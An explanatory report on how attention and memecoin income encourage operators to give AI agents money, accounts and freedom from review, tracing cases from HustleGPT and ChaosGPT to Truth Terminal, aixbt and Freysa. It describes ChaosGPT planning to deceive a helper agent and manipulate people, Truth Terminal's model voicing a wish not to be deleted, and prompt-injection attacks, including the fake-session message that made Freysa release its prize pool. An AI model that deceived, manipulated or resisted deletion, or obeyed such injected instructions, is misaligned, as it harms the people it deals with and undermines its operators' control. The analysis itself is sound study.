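# How audience attention encourages people to give AI agents more autonomy

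## What it means to give an agent autonomy, and how attention pays for it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. Its operator is the person or group that sets it up, gives it permissions and can stop it. Since 2023, operators have given agents money, social media accounts and very broad instructions while a public audience watched. Some of these operators earned a good deal from the attention. The best-known example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot on X that became the mascot of a cryptocurrency token in 2024. These cases share a possible conflict of interest, because attention may give an operator a reason to loosen control over an agent while other people bear some of the resulting harm.

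### The agent loop

A plain chatbot answers a message and stops, while an agent keeps working towards a goal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a cycle in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. An ordinary piece of software called the harness runs this cycle. It gives the model a text containing the goal, the instructions and a record of everything so far. The model reads the text and writes a next step, such as a request to search the web or send an email. The harness carries out the request (programmers say the model "calls a tool"), adds the result to the text and gives the longer text back to the model. The cycle ends when the model writes that it has finished, or when someone stops it. Words like "plan" and "decide" are shorthand here. Reid and colleagues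 use them for outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them, and imply nothing about understanding or intent.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes two properties of the loop that matter to anyone responsible for an agent. First, the steps are not fixed in advance, so an agent may take a different route each time it does the same task. Second, the results of early steps become input to later ones. A public agent that reads replies to its posts therefore takes in text that its audience wrote. Some of that text may be a prompt injection, an instruction that a stranger plants for the agent to read and that the agent obeys as if it came from its operator.

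### The five grants

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, not an automatic result of better models. A weak agent that runs unattended has more autonomy than a very capable one that has to consult its user before every action. Their scale is based on the user's role, which ranges from driving all the work to observing it. Their definition of autonomy doesn't depend on the agent's tools, so they consider an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised to be highly autonomous, with little "agency".

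That separation is useful to a software designer but less useful for public experiments, because the damage an agent can do depends on its reach and its supervision together. Autonomy here means how much an agent can do without a person approving it, described by five things people can give an agent: money, accounts, tools, an open-ended goal, and freedom from review.

Money lets an agent buy, trade, tip and pay for the computers it runs on. Accounts, such as an X profile or an email address, let it contact strangers under its own name. Tools let it browse the web, run code and access files on somebody's machine. An open-ended goal, such as "make money", states an aim but not the acceptable means. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) imagine an operator who tells an agent to grow its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent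 launches a pyramid scheme. In their milder example, which is closer to the subject of attention, an agent told to collect retweets might learn that trolling is the most efficient method.

Human review means that a person reads and approves an action before it takes effect. Many people give it up even without an audience. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have partly replaced approving actions beforehand with watching and stepping in.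 This is reasonable when a mistake is a bad line of code, but it works much less well for a payment or a public post, where the harm may be complete by the time anyone steps in.

The risk of each grant also depends on the others. A wallet is close to harmless if the agent has one narrow task and a person confirms each payment, but it is much riskier if the goal is "make money" and nobody confirms anything. Agents that hold all five grants are unusual. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though Claude itself classified the calls. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, also notes that most agents are not fully autonomous.

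### Wallets and the off switch

For a long time, it was difficult to give an agent control of money. Banks have to identify their customers, and they can halt a payment or freeze an account, as Marino and Juels point out. A program has no identity documents, but it doesn't need them to use a crypto wallet. The wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys, which exist independently of any human identity, as PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI* explains. Any person or program that can sign with the private key can spend the money. In *When AI agents start making payments*, Kennedy (2026) quotes Brian Armstrong, the founder of the crypto exchange Coinbase, on agents: "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet." Coinbase sells wallets for agents, so Armstrong has a commercial interest in drawing this contrast.

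The contrast has also weakened. *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Ant International introduced a business account that agents can use under set permissions. Several financial technology firms now issue company cards to agents, with spending limits and restrictions on merchants, according to *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (PYMNTS, 2026). *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that try to shop with a customer's card number, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Crypto remains the easiest route in that no institution has to agree first, but nobody can reverse a mistaken transfer. Exchanges and companies that hold wallets for their customers can still demand identification, and issuers of stablecoins (tokens that track the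 dollar) can freeze those tokens.

In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) argue that a wallet gives an agent automation, meaning that it can trade and pay without a person approving each transaction. Promoters often suggest that a wallet also makes an agent independent, an idea the paper lists among the misconceptions about its field. A wallet does not protect the agent from shutdown, because an administrator can still turn off its server. An operator who created the wallet can usually keep a copy of the key as well. The exception would be an agent that runs on a network no single party controls. Marino and Juels describe early products of that kind, and Allen and colleagues treat agents that nobody can shut down as an emerging threat. Operators who run an agent on their own laptop or a rented server can still turn it off, and they keep a good part of the responsibility.

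### How attention becomes income

Attention income is whatever an operator gains from being watched. Some of it is cash. Video and social platforms pay popular accounts a share of advertising revenue, and viewers of a live stream can donate in response to a particular moment. Followers bring in no money at first, but they are an audience for the operator's next project and can attract sponsors. A person whose demonstration has spread widely may also get investment or a job. Either can be worth far more than advertising revenue, but these gains are the hardest to measure because nobody knows what the same person would have earned without the attention.

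The most direct conversion runs through memecoins, crypto tokens with no business behind them, whose price depends on how many people are talking about them. A creator fee is a share of each trade in such a token. It works in three steps:

1. Someone launches a token and names the wallet that will receive the fee. On Bankr, a service that lets people and agents handle crypto by typing requests, one sentence is enough, and Bankr covers the network charges for up to 50 launches a day.
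2. Each time anyone buys or sells the token, the software of the exchange takes a small percentage and sets the creator's share aside.
3. The holder of the named wallet claims what has accumulated.

Bankr's *How Do I Launch a Token?* sets the fee at 1.2% of every trade, with 95% of the fee going to the creator. A million dollars of trading produces $12,000 in fees, of which the creator receives $11,400. Other platforms use a similar system with different rates. Raydium's *How creator fees work* describes a vault that collects fees from each swap until the creator withdraws them. An earlier scheme on the launch site Pump.fun paid creators up to 0.95% per trade on small tokens, falling to 0.05% as a token's total value neared $20 million, according to Brave New Coin's *Pump.fun Introduces Creator Fee Sharing System to Rebalance Platform Incentives*.

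This income comes from trading, whichever way the price moves. "You only care that there is continuous volume," the analyst Nicolai Søndergaard told Suderman (2025), in *Trump meme coin's creators have already made $320 million in fees*. The coin in that article had nothing to do with AI, but it shows how quickly publicity turns into money. Its creators took more than $1.3 million in trading fees in the week after the announcement of a dinner with the president for the largest holders. If an agent has a token, a blunder that people argue about may produce as much trading as a success. Many creators also hold the token, though, and that part of their reward does depend on the price. Bankr, for example, gives them 15% of the supply by default, released over two years.

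Fees can also pay to run the agent itself. The documentation of Base, a blockchain on which Bankr operates, presents token launches as a way for agents to fund their own computing. An agent funded this way runs for as long as people keep trading its token.

### A small model of the operator's choice

The hypothesis is that an operator picks the level of autonomy, *a*, that maximizes *A(a) − L(a)*, where *A(a)* is the income from attention and *L(a)* is the loss the operator bears, such as a drained wallet, a banned account, or an angry employer. Autonomy also causes a loss to others, *X(a)*, so the net result for everyone, including the operator, is *A − L − X*. Because the operator's calculation leaves out *X*, more autonomy can benefit the operator while making people as a whole worse off. *X* includes losses to people who chose to take part, such as buyers of a token, while "external harm"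 covers only damage to people who did not.

Here is an example in which every figure is invented:

| | With human review | Without human review |
|---|---|---|
| Attention income | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Operator's own loss | $50 | $500 |
| Loss to others | $0 | $6,000 |
| **Operator's result** | **$950** | **$4,500** |
| **Result for everyone** | **$950** | **−$1,500** |

Without review, the operator is $3,550 better off and the world as a whole is $2,450 worse off. This result requires neither malice nor miscalculation by the operator. If anything, the table understates the loss to the world, because it counts all the attention income as a gain, and any of that money that came from token traders only changed hands.

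The operator would do better to keep reviewing if it had to pay more than about 59% of the damage to others (3,550 divided by 6,000), or if audience income from the unreviewed agent fell below $1,450. A small fine or a modest drop in viewers would therefore not change the operator's decision.

The whole argument depends on the assumption that an agent gets more attention when people stop reviewing its posts. This is plausible, because a person who approves each post also removes the surprises, and surprises are much of what people come to see. But Anthropic's figures indicate that operators also drop review for private reasons, such as convenience and growing trust, so an audience is at most one of several causes.

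### Overstated autonomy

Audiences reward the autonomy they believe an agent has, so an operator can earn income through overstated autonomy, which means presenting output that a person wrote, chose or prompted as the agent's own independent act. The crude method is to ghostwrite the posts. Subtler methods are to generate fifty posts and publish the strangest one, or to tell the agent what to talk about and leave the instruction out of the screenshot. This possibility affects how much anyone should believe about any public agent.

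In the invented example, an operator who secretly keeps reviewing while claiming otherwise earns $5,000 and loses $50, for a net of $4,950. This is better than either honest option, and it prevents the $6,000 of damage. But the operator may be exposed. If exposure would cut the income to the $1,000 of an openly reviewed agent, pretending beats really dropping review only while the chance of exposure is below about 11%. The model therefore predicts a lot of pretended autonomy where faking is hard to detect, and real autonomy with real damage where it is easy to detect.

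Readers of a post often can't tell whether a human approved what the agent did, because any approval happened on someone else's computer. Even the company that supplies the model may not know. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that looks autonomous in its data may have human review at a later stage that the company cannot observe. This uncertainty gives operators a second use for the claim that an agent acted autonomously. When an agent does something harmful, saying "the agent did it on its own" shifts blame away from the person who gave it its permissions, and if the audience accepts that account, the operator also loses less.

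## Early cases, from prank bots to ChaosGPT (1980s to 2023)

Programs were posting to audiences decades before language models could use tools. In 1984 a program called Mark V. Shaney was posting odd messages to net.singles, a discussion group on the early forum network Usenet. Rob Pike had designed it at Bell Labs, with code by two colleagues. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) reproduces the usual description of the method, in which the program stored every run of three consecutive words in a sample text. It then started from two words, randomly picked a third that had followed them in the sample, moved along by one word and repeated. Many readers took Shaney for a real person, and some who didn't wanted it shut down.

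Shaney held only one of the five grants, an account, and there is no sign that anybody earned money from it. Pike had earlier written prank characters by hand and found it too much work, so convenience was already a reason to automate. (In December 2025 Pike was himself furious about an email from an AI agent.)

Thirty years later, the Swiss artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo gave a bot money to spend. Their Random Darknet Shopper had $100 in bitcoin a week to buy random goods from a dark web market, according to Sophos (2015). It shopped for about three months, so it could spend roughly $1,300 at most. The artists exhibited what arrived, including ten ecstasy tablets and a scan of a Hungarian passport. *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge* (Gorton, 2015) also lists untaxed cigarettes and a set of fire brigade master keys.

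On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor in St. Gallen seized the bot and its purchases. Three months later the office returned everything except the ecstasy, which it had destroyed, and took no further action against the artists. Gorton reports that the office considered possession of the drugs justified because the work had sparked a reasonable public debate. The audience therefore seems to have reduced the artists' legal risk, since someone who ran the same bot in private could hardly have used that defence.

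### HustleGPT

On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI". Mollman (2023) prints the whole prompt in *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it*. The model had $100, and its only goal was to turn this into as much money as possible, as fast as possible, without breaking the law. Fall promised to do everything it said except manual labor.

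In *How to use AI to bootstrap* (2023), an interview published by the financial technology company Mercury, Fall recalls that he first told ChatGPT to be a ruthless entrepreneur with no moral compass. When it refused, he fell back on the $100 version of the prompt.

This was an open-ended goal with a budget, but GPT-4 had no wallet, accounts or tools, and a person carried out every step. The model suggested a website about eco-friendly products, called Green Gadget Guru, which would earn commission on whatever its readers bought. In the original Twitter thread, Fall (2023) describes buying the domain name for $8.16, paying $28 for hosting and redrawing the logo in a design program. As a branding designer he thought the logo was a bad idea, but he used it anyway. He could have refused any step, so HustleGPT was a chatbot whose user was unusually willing to follow its instructions. Fall was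 open about this. But he made the most important decision himself, which was to tell the story on Twitter. Know Your Meme's *HustleGPT* quotes a critic who complained that the thread was the main source of income and hadn't been the AI's idea.

The first tweet reached 20 million views within days. By 19 March, Fall's follower count had risen from 3,713 to 87,903. He opened a chat server with a $5 entry fee, and more than 1,000 people quickly joined.

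How much Fall raised is less clear. The thread mentions $100 from a first investor and later $500 for a 2% share, which valued the days-old company at $25,000. It also gives a balance of $1,378.84. Mercury reports that Fall raised this amount in a single day and then took no more funding, but in the thread it is cash on hand and includes $100 of his own. The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* gives a much higher total of about $7,800, which Fall claimed after four days. Harrison Dupré, in *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business?*, gives about $7,700 but could not establish whether the money ever went into the business.

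After a month, the website had sold nothing, and the project had made $130, mostly from promoted tweets about the idea. If all of the first 1,000 members paid the $5 to join the chat server, entry fees brought in nearly forty times as much. On 12 April Fall announced that HustleGPT would take second place to his other work, and many followers accused him of grifting. The site still had only one real article and a lot of placeholder text, and a few months later it returned only an error message. Harrison Dupré thought Fall was a good salesman who went far more viral than expected and failed to follow through, and did not think he was malicious.

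The people who had sent money bore the losses. They had chosen to take part, so this was not external harm, but they lost money even though a person was approving everything. Human review protects outsiders from an agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect backers if the operator drops the project.

Imitators followed within days. *The HustleGPT Challenge* (jtmuller5, 2023) listed 202 ventures with an AI "co-founder", 27 of which had made at least one dollar. A single donation was enough to be counted among the 27, which included Green Gadget Guru. Mollman thought the bigger opportunity was the audience, and compared people who shared their experiences with AI to the first YouTube celebrities who played video games on camera.

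### Auto-GPT and continuous mode

Some of the people watching wanted to remove the human assistant. The investor Yohei Nakajima told Fortune (2023) that he had noticed the HustleGPT trend and thought it might be possible to automate the entire process. He built a prototype of a company run by GPT-4 and tweeted about it. A friend called it "babyAGI", and Nakajima, who was not primarily a software developer, was surprised when programmers began to run his code.

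Auto-GPT, the better-known program, has a similar link. Its developer, Toran Bruce Richards, appears in jtmuller5's list with a venture called EntrepreneurGPT, described as "Autonomous GPT-4". He released Auto-GPT on 30 March, two weeks after Fall's first tweet. The sequence is suggestive, but Richards may well have been working on the idea anyway, so the list is weaker evidence than Nakajima's own account. The attention Fall received for a fully supervised stunt encouraged at least one other person to try giving the model more autonomy, although it did not lead Fall to do so.

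Auto-GPT is an early form of the agent loop. The user gives it a name, a role and up to five goals. At each step the model writes its "thoughts", its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command such as a web search, so in effect it writes much of its own next prompt.

By default, the program stops after each action. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the page that introduced the program on the code-sharing site GitHub, explains that the user types "y" to authorize one command, "y" with a number to authorize a batch, or "n" to quit. Adding the word "continuous" to the start-up command removes these stops. The page advises against this, warning that continuous mode is "potentially dangerous" and that the AI may run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". AutoGPT's later user guide repeats the warning and lists an option that limits the number of steps in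 this mode. Under the GitHub page's terms, users are solely responsible for what they do with the program's output and agree to cover any claims against its developers.

Richards gained from the attention too. The page asked for donations and listed sponsors, and in October 2023 his company raised $12 million from investors. That is far more than any operator in these early cases is known to have earned, though nobody can say how much the company would have raised if its program had been less famous.

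### ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023, six days after Auto-GPT's release, an anonymous user posted a YouTube video, roughly 25 minutes long, of a modified copy called ChaosGPT running in continuous mode. The operator had cast it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and given it five goals: to wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation, and live forever. According to Futurism, it could browse the web, read and write files, run code and communicate with other GPT agents. It also had a Twitter account, and money was the only one of the five grants it lacked.

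Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that the program's first printed thought was that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. It searched Google and, from a news article, picked out the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961. It had no means of acquiring one. It then proposed tweeting about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons.

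ChaosGPT later started a helper agent running on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to research deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT then planned to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. When this also failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes a somewhat comic log in which the program reasons that it needs more power, that manipulating people is the best way to get it, and that the manipulation should stay within the law.

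A second video followed within days. Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’* reports that the program prioritized its more achievable goals and chose manipulation. It planned to analyze the comments on its tweets, answer them and research ways to influence people's emotions. The audience's replies were now part of the agent's input. One of its tweets said that the masses are easily swayed. The program also wrote that destroying humanity might require power and resources that it did not have.

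When Vice first reported on it, the Twitter account had posted two tweets and had 19 followers. By the second report, it had about 2,600 followers. Know Your Meme counted more than 119,000 views of the first video in a week and more than 400 likes for the most popular early tweet. Twitter later suspended the account. The operator's earnings are unknown, and anonymity would have made it hard to turn the fame into a job or a reputation.

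Reports also differ on which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder says it ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid service. IFLScience quotes the Auto-GPT developers' description of their program as "driven by GPT-4", but Auto-GPT also had a GPT-3.5-only mode for people without access to GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 helper doesn't show that the main program ran on GPT-3.5, since a main program on GPT-4 could have started one.

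It is also hard to know how independent the program was. The operator wrote its character and goals and chose which recordings viewers saw. In *ChaosGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one programmer asked how anybody knew the program was running at all, and added that if it was running on a laptop, everything would stop when the laptop was off. The programmer thought it was closer to a troll bot than a hacker, because most critical systems need a password and the program had no particular skill at getting around one.

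### Attention and harm in 2023

ChaosGPT shows how easily an operator could get attention by giving an agent an alarming goal. Other people were using Auto-GPT for market research and headphone reviews, but the copy that made the news within two days was the one told to destroy humanity. Continuous mode added to the drama, but the headlines were about the goal. The goal took only a few words to write, and it did little harm to the operator or anyone else. Futurism found the experiment worrying mostly because of the human motivations behind it.

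HustleGPT is a partial counterexample to the idea that audiences reward a lack of human review. It had a person at every step, and after four days it had given Fall more than thirty times as many followers as ChaosGPT gained in its first week or so. The comparison is rough, since Fall used a real name, started with an audience and offered people a way to get rich, which may appeal to more people than talk of ending the world. Even so, the most successful AI spectacle of that spring gave the model almost no autonomy. Mercury reports that the viral interest gave Fall a reason to log on daily and share the next instruction, so the attention made him work harder, but it didn't lead him to give the model more permissions.

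More autonomy didn't lead to more harm in these cases either. Backers of the supervised project got little or nothing for their money, while the unsupervised ChaosGPT only posted rude tweets about a few people. Its operator had given it an extremely destructive goal and let it act without approval, but it was harmless mainly because it could do little more than search, print plans and tweet. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so an operator who repeats the stunt can no longer assume the agent will fail.

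## Truth Terminal and the agents with their own tokens (2024 to 2025)

Truth Terminal, the next public agent to become famous, had money, the one resource ChaosGPT had not been given. Strangers sent its crypto wallet tokens worth more than $600,000 in less than a week. Its operator was Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer who, according to The Information, lives in rural New Zealand. The money is fairly easy to trace because it moved on a public blockchain, but it is much harder to establish how much of the bot's behavior was its own doing.

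### Infinite Backrooms

Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the project began as a hobby. In early 2024 he started talking to Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, about sex, consciousness and disappearing into the void, and gently pushed it out of its usual role as an assistant. The conversations took up his evenings, so he automated them by connecting two copies of the model and letting them answer each other endlessly. He gave one copy instructions full of ideas about self-awareness and told the other to simulate a computer. He stored the transcripts on a website called Infinite Backrooms.

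The site collected about 9,000 conversations. In roughly a third of them, Ayrey said, the two copies converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one conversation, they invented a religion about "goatse", an obscene picture that circulated on shock sites in the early 2000s. Ayrey thought this was likely to spread and wrote a paper about it.

He then tried to train a model on his own side of these conversations, so that a copy of himself could talk to Claude forever. He told Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that he further trained Llama, Meta's open model, on about 500 megabytes of text, a fairly small amount. A mistake in his code filled the training data with moments when something he said had made Claude refuse. The resulting model wrote like a crude teenager on an old internet forum, kept returning to goatse, and wrote that it didn't want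 Ayrey to delete it.

Ayrey later said in a podcast interview that he decided at this point to play "the gullible AI researcher", who talks to a language model and ends up doing its bidding. He put the model in chatrooms with other AIs, let it generate images and play video games, and set up an account for it on X. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* dates the account to 17 June 2024. (Pirate Wires says July, but other reports also have it posting by mid-June.)

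Ayrey gave the model an account and tools before it had an audience, so income from attention can't explain why he did so, unless he was already hoping for it. His role as the gullible researcher suggests that he did have an audience in mind. It also let him present every new permission as the model's idea.

### Andreessen's $50,000

On 8 July Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, posted "FREE @truth_terminal". The account had only a few dozen followers when he found it. The two then negotiated in public. The bot asked for its own processor and $10,000 to $15,000 for "ai tunings". It also asked for $20,000 to $30,000 as financial security in case somebody locked it up, according to Squiffs, in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

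Ayrey confirmed that month that he had created the bitcoin wallet. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that Andreessen knew he was giving money to Ayrey, and that both men were humorously playing up a good story for social media. Andreessen himself described the payment in similar terms, as an unconditional personal research grant to the bot "and its creator".

The bot had also pitched Andreessen its own token, which people could buy only if they had engaged with the bot enough. Squiffs reports that this quickly led users to "farm" interactions, replying to posts mainly in the hope of qualifying for something valuable later. So people were already replying to the bot for financial reasons three months before any successful token existed, and their replies made the account look livelier to everybody else. *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence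 LLM $50,000* (Walker, 2024) reports that other accounts asked the bot for work. Around the same time, the bot wrote that it must be protected from "tokenisation", so its posts are poor evidence of a settled plan.

### GOAT

In October the bot began posting about a new species of goatse called "Goatseus Maximus", which it would keep writing about until it existed. On 10 October an anonymous stranger turned the name into a memecoin, GOAT, on the launch site Pump.fun. The whole supply of about a billion tokens was worth $4,000 or $5,000 at launch. People who had bought some coaxed the bot into discussing it, and it soon wrote, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana." (Solana is the blockchain on which the token trades.)

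A week later the supply was worth $300 million. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* traces much of this rise to one post by an X account known for alarming claims about AI. The post said that Andreessen had sent $50,000 to an AI agent "to help it escape into the wild", and the agent had now "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. Many users took this to mean the AI had created the coin. The price doubled by the end of the day. Ayrey corrected the story, writing that someone else had made the coin and tagged the bot, "which then endorsed it".

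This is unusually direct evidence that overstated autonomy can be worth money, even when someone other than the operator overstates it. The price was already rising, though, so nobody can say how much of the jump came from the misunderstanding.

Andreessen said he had nothing to do with GOAT and didn't own any. There is no evidence against this, but his attention still helped the token. On 22 October, *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), the notes to an episode of their podcast, introduced the bot as "an autonomous chatbot" that generates its content independently. GOAT's total value then passed $725 million, and The Defiant's *GOAT Token Sparks Innovation in the Memecoin Trenches* suggests that the podcast may have caused the latest rise.

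The token's price peaked at $1.36 on 17 November 2024, which valued the supply at about $1.36 billion, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*. By April 2026 the supply was worth $18.9 million. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* showed a value of about $14.1 million in August 2026, 99% below the peak.

### The bot's wallet

The bot's GOAT went into a second wallet, on Solana. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) reports that an X user prompted the bot to create the wallet and the bot replied with an address, but also that it relied on human intermediaries to set wallets up. DL News thinks Ayrey probably created this one too. By 15 October, strangers had sent the wallet 1.93 million GOAT, then worth about $635,000. Other memecoins brought its total to about $656,000.

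By 24 October the wallet's value had reached $3.9 million, according to Coin Edition's *"Truth Terminal" Turns $50k into $3.9M Trading Solana Memecoins*. The headline is misleading. As the Daily Dot points out in a fact-check, the money came from memecoin traders' donations, not from the bot trading with Andreessen's grant.

A trader who owned a lot of some token had a good reason to send a little of it to the bot, because the rest of the holding might rise in value if the bot then posted about the token. Arkham suspected that some of the transfers were marketing, and Pirate Wires describes scammers and fans who made thousands of tokens in the bot's honor, posted at it nonstop and donated in the hope of publicity. The strategy worked well for Fartcoin, another token that the bot's posts had inspired, which reached a total value of $2.4 billion in January 2025.

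The donations also tied the wallet's value to what the bot posted. With 1.93 million GOAT, every ten-cent rise in the price added $193,000. Unlike a creator fee, donated tokens gain only when the price goes up, so the wallet rewarded enthusiasm. As the balance grew, "AI millionaire" became a headline, which brought more people to the account. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* summarizes the mechanism as "Memecoins turn attention into money." Ayrey wrote that the coin was interesting because it gave people an extra incentive to spread the meme.

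The wallet's value probably peaked after 24 October. The 1.93 million GOAT from the first week would have been worth $2.6 million at the November peak. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* reports that another memecoin later overtook GOAT, and Pirate Wires was calling the bot a multi-millionaire by March 2025. If the wallet still held the first week's GOAT in August 2026, it was worth about $27,000.

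### Who lost money

The people who lost most on GOAT bought it around November 2024 and kept it. Someone who spent $1,000 at the peak and never sold had about $10 left in August 2026. For a holder who had bought at the first day's lowest price, the tokens were still worth more than 700 times what they paid.

The total loss is unknown, but it was certainly much smaller than the fall in GOAT's total value from $1.36 billion to $14 million. That value is the latest price multiplied by the whole supply, most of which could never have sold at that price. In April 2026, liquidity equaled less than 8% of GOAT's nominal value. Apart from fees, memecoin trading mostly moves money from late buyers to early sellers. CoinMarketCap counted 75,900 holders in April 2026, but that count doesn't show what they paid, and it leaves out everyone who had already sold at a loss.

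Nearly all of these people chose to speculate, so their losses weren't external harm, though some seem to have bought because they believed something false about the bot. At the end of October 2024, a hacker cheated a smaller group by taking over Ayrey's own X account and promoting new tokens on it. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the hacker was in Australia, pulled out of each token once others had bought it, and lost the money in online casinos.

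### How much the bot decided

Reports differ somewhat on how posts reached the account. In July 2024 Walker described Ayrey as a curator who prompted the model and posted what it wrote. Ayrey told Agnew much the same. A language model can continue a text in many ways, and Ayrey said he chose among these "branches", picked out the important parts and steered towards whatever was new. But in October he said that he monitored the account in case he had to stop it from posting something racist, and that he had deleted only two posts, both of which showed the original goatse picture. This suggests that posts went up before he reviewed them. By March 2025 he was again talking about things he didn't let it tweet.

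He may well have changed the arrangement as the account grew. But throughout, he controlled the account, could block or delete any post, and apparently held the keys to the money. According to Protos, he could also shut down the bot at any time and, as the owner of its assets, had legal duties when it promoted a token.

The endorsement of GOAT is the hardest case. The Information says the bot hyped the coin "unprompted" by Ayrey, which is probably true, but Squiffs reports that traders prompted it by mentioning the token until it responded. Ayrey noticed and wrote that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", and that he would have to rethink how the bot handled mentions. In other words, every continuation he looked at advertised a token, because the replies the model was reading were full of them. At one point it promoted a coin after somebody threatened to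 throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave.

So the audience did much to steer the agent, and it had a financial stake in the result. Ayrey doesn't seem to have ordered the endorsement, but he left it up, and he had twice shown he was willing to delete a post he considered unacceptable.

Attention income doesn't always make an operator loosen control. He then built a filter that reduced the bot's dealings with crypto accounts, even though those accounts were the source of its fortune. He also said he had kept his own investment in GOAT "deliberately low". He probably had more at stake in his research lab, Upward Spiral, which aims to train models on what he calls pro-social values. A bot that advertised tokens all day would have reflected poorly on the lab. An operator who benefits mainly through reputation may have good reasons to turn down some of the money.

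Ayrey gave the bot more formal independence in January 2025, when he set up a foundation, in place of the planned legal trust, so that Truth Terminal could enter into contracts. It does so with the help of human custodians, so in practice people still act for it. Ayrey wants to treat the bot as a sovereign entity and hopes it will one day choose to become an investor and sit on his board. He says it has repeatedly offered to give him all its memecoin money.

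### Luna and aixbt

Truth Terminal acquired its token by accident, but other developers soon launched agents that had tokens from the start. Many used Virtuals Protocol, a platform that issues a token for each agent and takes a small percentage of every trade as a fee. Part of that fee can pay for the agent's computing.

One of the first was Luna, a virtual pop singer that streamed around the clock and had more than 500,000 followers on TikTok. In the autumn of 2024 its developers gave it a wallet, and it began tipping people on X with its own token. Unlike Truth Terminal, whose followers had paid for its attention, Luna paid its followers for their attention. The effect was much the same, because anyone who received a tip owned some of the token and had a reason to talk about it. The tips cost the developers little, because Luna paid in a token that its own popularity supported.

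The agent aixbt, which appeared on the same platform in November 2024, posted commentary on crypto markets. It read influential traders' posts and summarized which tokens were gaining interest. Its own token peaked at a total value of several hundred million dollars in January 2025. The agent's posts could plausibly move the prices of the tokens they mentioned, and it could also send money from its own wallet.

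In March 2025 the agent sent about $100,000 of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to an attacker. Marino and Juels describe this as a command injection attack. According to the agent's developer, known as rxbt, the attacker broke into the dashboard that the team used to control the agent and queued two malicious replies, which the agent carried out. Many people had assumed that someone tricked the bot with a clever reply on X. If the developer is right, the model wasn't especially easy to trick, because the instructions came through its operator's own channel. The theft was possible because a transfer of this size needed no second approval.

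The loss fell on the agent's own funds, and so on the people behind it.

### Freysa

The developers of Freysa turned this weakness into a game. In November 2024 they gave an AI agent control of a prize pool and told it never to release the money. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and whoever persuaded it to release the money would keep it. A message cost $10 at first, and the price rose by a little under 1% with every attempt. 70% of each fee went into the pool.

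The first 481 attempts failed. Players pretended to be security auditors, told Freysa that a transfer wouldn't break its rules, and picked apart the wording of its instructions. By the end a single message cost more than $400.

Attempt 482 won about $47,000. Freysa could respond by calling one of two functions, which approved or rejected a transfer. The winner announced a new session that replaced the earlier instructions, said the approving function was meant for money coming into the pool, and offered to contribute $100. Accepting a donation seemed consistent with Freysa's instructions to protect the pool, so it called the approving function, which sent the player the entire prize.

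The game had 195 players. All but the winner lost their fees, and nobody outside the game lost anything. The players knew the price of each message and could see that the odds were poor.

Freysa's developers had good reason to leave the decision to the agent, since a person who secretly vetoed the winning message would have ruined the game. Here the audience was paying for the absence of human review, and it paid more as the prize grew. Freysa was also much safer than aixbt, because the only harm it could do was to lose the prize pool, and the game was designed for someone to win that pool. The same openness to strangers' messages would have been reckless in an agent that held its operator's savings.

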